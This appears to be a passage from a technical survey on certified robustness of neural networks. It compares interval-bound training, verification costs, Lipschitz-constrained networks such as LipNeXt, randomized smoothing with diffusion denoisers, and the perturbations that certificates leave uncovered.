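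At 8/255 there was little to gain. All four methods contribute to the combined front, and IBP, the oldest, supplies some of the best results at high clean accuracy. One IBP network reaches 62.20% clean accuracy and 28.33% certified accuracy. At the other end of the front, an MTL-IBP network has about ten points less clean accuracy (51.87%) and seven points more certified accuracy (35.74%). Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.04% with IBP in 2018, so eight years of work on interval-based training have added less than four points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

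Chance accounts for some of the remaining differences. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so they disregard smaller differences. The five interval-based methods in the first table differ by at most 0.56 points in certified accuracy at 8/255.

The published percentages also overstate how often the verifier would succeed on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set. The certificates themselves remain valid. Kaulen and colleagues also used the test set to choose settings in their main experiments, for comparability, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for validation. The new fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255, though some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

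### Training time

Certified training took Wong and Kolter hundreds of times as long as ordinary training, but it no longer takes that long. Melis and colleagues list the time each method takes per batch of images in terms of T, the time for one ordinary training step. M is the number of attack steps and K is the number of classes. For AD-CERT, F is the time for one forward pass through the teacher. For TAPS, t is the part of T spent on the first portion of the network, which IBP handles. The last column is for eight attack steps, ten classes and a network that TAPS splits into two parts that take equal time.

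| Training | Cost per batch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | T | T |
| IBP | 2T | 2T |
| Adversarial (PGD) | (M + 1)T | 9T |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 10T |
| AD-CERT | (M + 2)T + F | 10T + F |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 46T |

IBP takes less compute per batch than adversarial training, and the methods that combine attacks with interval bounds add only one or two steps to IBP. TAPS is the exception because it runs a separate attack for each class. But certified training can need more passes through the data. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student trained for 240 epochs and its teacher for 30.

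Finding good settings multiplies the computation needed. The 300 training runs for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet, using one H100 graphics processor at a time.

### Verification time

For AD-CERT, certifying the test set usually took longer than training the network. Melis and colleagues measured these times on part of an A100 graphics processor.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Certifying the test set |
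|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 hours | 13 minutes |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 14.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 hours | 72.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 hours | 9.9 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 hours | 42.8 hours |

Verifying the CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 took 26 seconds per test image on average. This average includes images that needed no branch and bound, because the procedure skips misclassified images and runs the complete verifier only on those that AutoAttack and fast bounds leave undecided. That is too slow for most applications that must certify each new image before acting on it.

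Verification can take longer at smaller radii because branch and bound adds more to certified accuracy there. De Palma's original MTL-IBP network for 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with CROWN alone and 63.24% with branch and bound. For 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. At the larger radius, training has already made the intervals so tight that branch and bound can prove little more.

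A few difficult images take up most of the verification time. Verifying the ten networks on MTL-IBP's front for 2/255, each on 10,000 images, took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR's eleven networks, the total fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. The shorter limit lowered certified accuracy slightly but left the fronts nearly unchanged, so it was enough for comparing methods. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should now train networks to be quick to verify, instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

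### How large the networks are

The standard network in certified training research, CNN7, has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. For CIFAR-10 it has about 17 million weights, nearly all of them in the first fully connected layer. The adversarially trained network with the highest accuracy under attack has roughly twenty times as many weights.

Certified networks are hard to enlarge because interval bounds loosen with depth, while tighter bounds need more memory and time. Kaulen and colleagues compared the standard seven-layer network with narrower and wider versions, and with five- and nine-layer networks, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide seven-layer network gave very good results at many points of the trade-off, but the standard network and even some five-layer networks did so at other points. The 300-second limit used in this experiment may have favoured smaller networks.

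Verifiers can handle far more weights when the perturbation set is simple. VGG-16, the competition's image classifier, has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, its 18 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. Two other benchmarks contain networks of 67 and 68 million weights, but these have only two and five inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify unless one also knows which inputs may change and by how much.

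The competition's vision transformers are at the opposite extreme, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and 3,072 inputs that can all change. They were kept shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. One has two layers and splits each image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses sixteen patches. Both use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is only 59.78% and 62.21%, and the benchmark's radius is just 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN had more difficulty with them than with any other benchmark in 2026.

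### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are image patches or pieces of text. In an attention layer, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The layer multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

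Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, because queries and keys both depend on the input, whereas an affine layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Suppose one entry of a query and the matching entry of a key both equal x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product, x², lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how linear methods enclose each product between two planes. For q and k in [−1, 1], one valid lower plane is

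qk ≥ −q − k − 1

At q = k = 0, the product is 0 but the plane is at −1, an error of 1. A score sums one such product for each entry of the query, so many of these errors can accumulate before the softmax.

Softmax adds a further difficulty if the verifier bounds each attention weight separately, because separate bounds ignore the fact that the weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From these intervals alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the lower bounds already sum to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is larger than the second. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, keeps the sum as a constraint. It also replaces ordinary zonotopes with a version that allows products of noise terms, so that the scores in a first attention layer can stay exact.

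### Language models

Zhang and colleagues used this method to carry bounds through 124-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report that no earlier work had verified a model of even the smaller size from input to output.

They certify claims much narrower than robustness of the generated text. Most of these claims concern an attention head, one of several units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. A typical certificate proves that the head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, vary within a small ℓ∞ box. At radii of 0.001 to 0.002, the box extends only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the certificate doesn't cover rewording the prompt or replacing even one token.

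Within these limits, certification revealed a difference that researchers had missed when inspecting single inputs. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested these heads on 60 sentences. At radius 0.0005, they certified one head on every sentence and the other on 1.7% of them. At radius 0.002, they could certify neither head.

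Beyond the first layer, the guarantees are weaker. The method approximates all the earlier layers by one linear function and must bound the error of that approximation. There is a formula for a guaranteed bound, but in practice Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but an error estimated from samples is not enough for a proof. On the larger model, the method classified 41.1% of the attention patterns as stable, compared with 90.9% that survived sampling and attacks. It took about 2,700 seconds per input.

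Another approach leaves the language model out of the proof. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs classifies the list. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The verifier checks only the small network, and its proof covers a region around the numbers for known sentences, so a new paraphrase has a guarantee only if the language model maps it into that region.

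Methods that do not propagate bounds through each layer have scaled to larger models. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which the next section covers, have reached a billion parameters.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is inherent

Some loss of clean accuracy might be unavoidable for any robust network. The rest of the loss would then come from training on loose bounds, and better methods could remove it.

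An experiment by Melis and colleagues helps separate the two. They trained the AD-CERT student on CIFAR-10 without the IBP term, leaving only distillation on attacked images. The table compares this student with one trained using the full method and the same teacher.

| Radius | Without IBP: clean | Without IBP: attack | With IBP: clean | With IBP: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.64% | 73.62% | 79.21% | 68.38% |
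| 8/255 | 77.08% | 41.64% | 53.49% | 36.46% |

At 8/255, adding the IBP term lowers clean accuracy by almost 24 points and accuracy under attack by five. Unless AutoAttack misses many more adversarial examples on the network trained without the term, the clean accuracy was lost in making the network easier to verify, not in making it more robust. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that tight intervals restrict the signs of the weights.

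A better verifier would recover little of the lost accuracy. The AD-CERT student for 8/255 has an accuracy under attack of 36.69%, so even an exact verifier could add at most 0.85 points to its certified accuracy. At 2/255, it could add at most 3.31 points. Any larger improvement would require training a different network.

The approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees that suitable networks exist, and SortNet has achieved certified accuracy at 8/255 above the roughly 36% where interval-based training has levelled off. Tighter bounds alone have not solved the problem, because they are harder to optimise and too slow for large networks.

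Part of the gap between certified and empirical defences has to do with scale. At 8/255, the network with the best attack accuracy classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack, almost 38 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. It is nearly 32 points ahead of AD-CERT's own teacher, which is adversarially trained but has far fewer weights and no synthetic training images. The teacher's attack accuracy is only about six points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. In clean accuracy, the larger network leads the teacher by about 20 points, and the teacher leads AD-CERT by about the same amount. Loose bounds still contribute indirectly to the larger network's lead over the teacher, since they are one reason certified networks have stayed small.

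The evidence therefore suggests that current training methods cause most of the loss at 8/255, but it does not prove it, because the teacher's true robust accuracy is unknown. If that accuracy were far below 42%, some of the clean accuracy the student lost would have been traded for a real gain in robustness, and no verifier can yet rule that out.

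## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

Bound propagation bounds a network's outputs over one perturbation set at a time, and on large networks the bounds become loose or slow to compute. Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing avoid this calculation. A Lipschitz certificate uses a global limit on how fast the network's scores can change, so the margin at a single input gives a safe radius. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Both have produced certificates on ImageNet, mostly for ℓ2 balls.

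### From a constant to a radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If the margin m has constant K, a change of length ε lowers it by at most Kε. The decision therefore holds for every radius below m(x)/K. With several classes, it is more convenient to bound the whole list of scores. When that list moves by a distance s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·s, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

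margin / (√2 K).

For an ℓ∞ ball, a factor of 2 replaces √2.

The usual way to bound K is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that this product is a valid bound. For example, if one function stretches distances at most threefold and the next at most twofold, the two together stretch them at most sixfold. The constant of an affine layer is its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

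The first layer of the example network sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2, x1), whose squared length is 3x1² + 2x2², so it stretches vectors by a factor of at most √3. The output weights −1, −1 and 1 also have norm √3, so K is at most √3 × √3 = 3. The margin at (0, 0) is 1.5, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.5/3 = 0.5. The true radius is 1.5, because (1.5, 0) is one of the nearest points where the margin reaches zero.

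Most of this loss comes from multiplying the norms. The first layer stretches the x1 direction most, and sends (1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The output layer responds most strongly to a different direction, (−1, −1, 1). It maps (1, 1, 1) to −1, whereas a vector of the same length along (−1, −1, 1) would give 3. The margin's true Lipschitz constant is √2, which would certify a radius of 1.06. The rest of the loss comes from using a global constant, which is set by the steepest region, here one with negative x1, even if the margin falls more slowly on the way to the nearest counterexample. Linear bounds with slope 1 also certify 1.06 for ℓ2 balls, and IBP certifies 0.375.

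In a deep network such mismatches occur at every layer, and the product can become far too large to be useful. A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 reduces it to zero.

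### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I and keeps the length of every vector. Because it stretches all directions equally, the worst directions of successive layers cannot be misaligned. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound for a stack of orthogonal layers is exactly 1. The reflection H from the section on IBP is orthogonal, so the product stays at 1 however many times a network applies H.

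A ReLU activation can still shorten vectors, so the network may change more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows and end up with small margins. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values and preserves length.

An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix lose its orthogonality. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies:

- A penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights W back towards orthogonality, but usually only gets them close.
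- A formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) gives an orthogonal matrix for any trainable θ, but training has to evaluate and differentiate it at every step.
- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that W never leaves it.

Orthogonal layers give large certificates only if the margins are also large. Losses for Lipschitz networks commonly subtract √2Kε from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy. This is the certified loss from the earlier section, with L_i = m_i − √2Kε as the lower bound on each margin.

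### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks used to stop improving with size well below a billion weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion by making orthogonal training faster and removing convolutions.

The optimiser multiplies each weight matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. Such an exponential is always a rotation. In two dimensions,

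A = [[0, −t], [t, 0]]

gives a rotation by the angle t. Computing the exponential exactly takes too long for large matrices, but large networks train with small steps, so Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 when the norm of A is below 0.05 and add further terms for larger steps. In two dimensions this shortcut multiplies lengths by √(1 + t⁴/4), an error of at most two parts in ten million per step. The errors accumulate, so once per epoch the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

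LipNeXt also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Attention is unsuitable because its products of queries and keys change ever faster as the inputs grow. Hu and colleagues prove that a one-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shifts, and the activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

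The table gives ImageNet results for ℓ2 radii. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks, and this version of BRONet was also trained on synthetic images.

| Network | Weights | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
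| BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement is large at radius 1. At radius 36/255 (about 0.14), the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet with less than a twentieth as many weights. However, the LipNeXt used no synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is almost five points higher.

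Scale does help within the design. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. Size also adds relatively little to training time. On eight H100 processors, an epoch takes 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-weight network and 10.5 minutes for an 86-million-weight BRONet, whose convolutions need slower arithmetic.

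On CIFAR-10 with synthetic images, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights had 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 81.7% of images at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. A BRONet-style network with 68 million weights had 87.2% clean accuracy and certified 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the same radii. Here too, the extra weights improved clean accuracy more than certified accuracy at the larger radii.

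Lipschitz certificates need only the margin from one forward pass. They are deterministic, provided rounding errors do not push the true constant above the assumed one.

### A majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and defines a new one:

g(x) = the class that f(x + noise) returns most often,

where the noise adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every input. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. If f returns class A with probability at least p > ½ under noise around x, then g returns A everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

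R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives R = 1.16. The theorem holds without further assumptions about f, which can have any architecture and any number of weights.

The proof looks for the worst classifier consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the input by δ, so that the noise is now centred on x + δ. Some points become more likely than before and others less, and the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. To make class A as rare as possible after the move, the worst classifier assigns A to the points whose likelihood rose least or fell most. These points form a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this half-space to have probability p before the move, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, class A has probability

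Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the numerical example the boundary is 1.16 away, and a move of that length puts the centre of the noise exactly on it.

The real classifier could be this worst one, so no method that uses only p can certify a larger radius. With a separate upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up class, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p.

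Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. The constant therefore comes from the noise, rather than from the architecture as in LipNeXt. With two classes, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero at the decision boundary, so dividing it by the constant gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

For the example network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, noise makes the margin negative about 0.3% of the time. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37, while the smoothed decision actually changes at a distance of about 1.50. The certificate would be exact if the line x1 = 1.5 were the only boundary. But some noisy samples cross the boundaries above and below, and the radius must be computed as if every negative sample lay in the direction of the attack.

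### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the class and the radius that the formula gives for it. Otherwise abstain.

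If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, this bound gives a certified radius of 1.145, compared with 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius to 3.81σ for 100,000 copies and 3.20σ for 10,000. A small σ can therefore keep the certified radius small even when the network is almost always right. At σ = 0.25, the example network classifies practically every copy correctly, but the procedure certifies a radius of at most 0.95.

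Each certificate has a failure probability of up to 0.1%, so in the worst case a run over 10,000 images would produce ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable where security is critical, and object that a lower one takes many more samples. But reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same maximum radius. With the number of samples fixed at 100,000, the same reduction lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

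An ordinary prediction from the smoothed classifier also needs a vote, though a smaller one, and the classifier abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12% with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates by moving inputs within the certified ball to points where the vote is nearly tied. The theorem guarantees the outcome of an infinite vote at those points, but a finite vote may lead the classifier to abstain.

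### Removing the noise first

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 194, while certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5.

In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise in stages, so they are already trained to denoise. At stage t, the model's input is an image multiplied by √a_t, plus noise of variance 1 − a_t. The method picks the stage where (1 − a_t)/a_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a_t and uses the model to estimate the clean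 image in one step. Running all the stages in sequence took longer and gave lower accuracy, possibly because each stage adds new noise and destroys information.

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 without any training, using an existing 552-million-weight diffusion model and 305-million-weight classifier. But the denoiser's output still differs from a clean image, and the classifier was not trained on such errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the worst of these errors, using gradient steps to find noise that causes it to misclassify the denoised image.

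| Method, ImageNet | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row is uncertain by about five points either way because it is based on only 100 images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tuned the method of Carlini and colleagues on ordinary denoised images, which gave 68% at radius 0.5 and 59% at radius 1. The change from 2019 to 2022 is much better established than the one from 2022 to 2025.

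### Choosing the noise for each input

No single value of σ suits every radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per image. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 86.61% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 57.02%, but the cap on the certified radius ruled out any certificate at radius 1. With σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 19.34%, but clean accuracy dropped to 47.98%.

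If the noise level σ depends on the input, the proof has a gap, because an attacker could change σ along with the image. Sun and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds as long as σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They train a second network to choose σ, then smooth that network too and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together. A certificate took 22.58 seconds on one consumer graphics processor, compared with 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing.

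On ImageNet, their classifier certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. The method of Carlini and colleagues, with σ fixed at 0.5, did better at the first two radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but certified nothing at radius 2. Choosing σ per input thus lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii, but does not raise accuracy at every radius. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead adapt the denoising to the input in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, and report higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

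### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues proved that, if p is all one knows about the base classifier, the largest set that Gaussian noise can certify is an ℓ2 ball. The largest ℓ∞ box inside a ball of radius R has its corners on the ball's surface, so its radius is R/√d, where d is the number of inputs. On ImageNet, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.66/255, which is less than one step of brightness.

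Higher resolution allows more noise but does not overcome the barrier. If an image is four times as wide and high, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier could then tolerate four times the σ and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

Smoothing is still competitive at small radii on small images. A CIFAR-10 box of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5 covers the whole box. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of test images at that radius after fine-tuning, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. AD-CERT certified 65.08% at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of only 79.21%. The comparison favours smoothing, because its two networks have 137 million weights in total and its classifier also learned from a large outside set of images. A box of radius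 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where smoothing does much worse. For example, the classifier of Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at ℓ2 radius 1.75, against 35.84% for AD-CERT and 40.39% for SortNet at 8/255.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz constants | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main norm | ℓ∞, also ℓ2 | ℓ2, ℓ∞ with special designs | ℓ2 |
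| Guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Probabilistic, usually 99.9% |
| Classifier certified | The network itself | The network itself | The vote |
| Training | Loss with computed bounds | Constrained layers, loss for large margins | Noisy images, or a ready-made denoiser |
| One prediction | One pass | One pass | 100 passes or more |
| One certificate | Seconds to minutes with branch and bound | No extra passes | 10,000 to 100,000 passes |
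| Large examples | About 17 million weights (CNN7) | 2 billion weights | 857 million weights |

Smoothing certifies only the vote. Running the base classifier once on a clean image gives no guarantee, and that classifier may be as easy to attack as it was without smoothing. Bound propagation and Lipschitz constants instead certify the network that makes the prediction.

Smoothing also adds computation to every prediction. A smoothed classifier needs a vote over noisy samples even when no certificate is required, whereas a network with certified training can predict in one pass and needs the verifier only for a proof. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the usual number of samples for a certificate as tens or hundreds of thousands. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 images per second on an A100, so a certificate from 100,000 samples takes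 about two minutes. Cullen and colleagues note that the samples can be processed in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the total computation.

In return, smoothing can use the most accurate networks available. At ℓ2 radius 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of images with a clean accuracy of 77.1%, while the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Architecture does not explain the whole difference, because LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet and the other classifier had extra data. Still, the 32-point gap favours smoothing for anyone who can accept a small failure probability and thousands of passes. Only the Lipschitz approach is fast enough when every prediction needs a proof within milliseconds.

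Combining Lipschitz bounds with random noise has not yet closed this gap. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds noise inside a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and reports a certified accuracy of 41.1% on ImageNet at radius 1, which is below the 2022 result for denoised smoothing. The paper also lists plain smoothing at 0% for this radius with σ = 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues had measured 37% in the same setting, so the reported advantage over older methods is unreliable.

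## Attacks that a valid certificate does not cover

A valid certificate can still leave a system open to attack, because attackers can use perturbations outside the set the certificate covers and because the certified decision may be wrong. Researchers have widened the set in several ways, but this does not help when the decision is wrong.

### Other norms

A certificate for one norm also covers some changes measured in another. Suppose a verifier has certified the ℓp ball of radius r in d dimensions, where the ℓp length of a change δ is

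‖δ‖p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓ2 norm is the case p = 2, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. We want the largest ℓq ball that fits inside the certified ball.

If q is at most p, the largest ℓq ball that fits inside a certified ℓp ball of radius r also has radius r. It fits because the ℓp length of a change is never more than its ℓq length. No larger ℓq ball fits because a change to a single input number has the same length in both norms.

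If q is greater than p, the ball has to shrink. By the power mean inequality,

‖δ‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) ‖δ‖q,

with equality when every input number changes by the same amount. The largest ℓq ball inside the certified one therefore has radius

r · d^(1/q − 1/p).

Cullen and colleagues give the same conversion as a theorem.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Changing every value by 3/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.65, which the certificate does not cover. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because changing one value by 9/255 already exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

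A converted certificate may understate how much the network can withstand. The example network keeps its decision at (0, 0) for every ℓ2 radius below 1.5. Converting this to ℓ∞ gives 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06, although the true ℓ∞ limit is also 1.5. It is better to certify directly in the norm that matters, or in several norms, since two certificates for the same input cover every change within either certified radius.

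### Rotations, patches and camera moves

Rotating an image by a few degrees can turn a pixel near an edge from black to white, a change of 255/255, while the image still shows the same thing. An ℓ∞ box large enough to include that change would include every possible image. Geometric certificates instead describe the set of rotated images by the angle, so the set has one dimension rather than thousands.

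Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a tool for such certificates. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. For each pixel, the tool encloses the brightness between two linear functions of the angle θ. The lower one takes three steps:

1. Compute the rotated image at a few sample angles, and fit the line Aθ + B that lies below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
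2. Compute a limit K on how fast the gap between the pixel's brightness and the line can change with the angle.
3. Divide the range of angles, of width w, into N equal parts and measure the gap at the middle of each. No angle is further than w/(2N) from a midpoint, so the gap is never less than the smallest measured value minus Kw/(2N). Shift the line by this amount.

If the range is 1° wide, K is 0.5 per degree and N is 250, the last step loses at most 0.001 of the brightness scale. CROWN then carries the resulting linear functions through the network as usual.

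Super-DeepG certified 98 of the first 100 MNIST test images for all rotations up to 30° in either direction, which is every image that the network classified correctly. It split the range into 1° intervals and took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for its predecessor, DeepG. With 6° intervals, it certified only 86 images. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65 of 100 images for rotations up to 10°, with a clean accuracy of 74%. On TinyImageNet, using a network without geometric training, it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations up to 5°.

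Networks can also be trained for certified robustness to geometric transformations. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such training method with deterministic guarantees and verified a network for autonomous driving. Its verifier uses plain intervals and is very fast, but it works well mainly on networks trained for it. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it certified at most 23% of images, however finely Cohen and colleagues split the range of angles.

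Rotation certificates cover every angle in the stated range, including angles between the sampled ones. They assume a particular way of computing the rotated pixels. A rotation combined with a small amount of noise needs a new proof.

A patch attack replaces a block of pixels with anything the attacker likes. Norm balls of the usual size don't cover this, because turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, an ℓ2 length of 1.73. But if the patch's position is known, the perturbation set is still a box, in which the block's pixels can take any value and the others stay fixed. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore counts patches among the changes that a verifier such as DeepPoly can handle directly. If the position is unknown, the verifier must cover every position, and a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. The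 proof then covers any content in one patch of that size, but not a larger patch or two patches.

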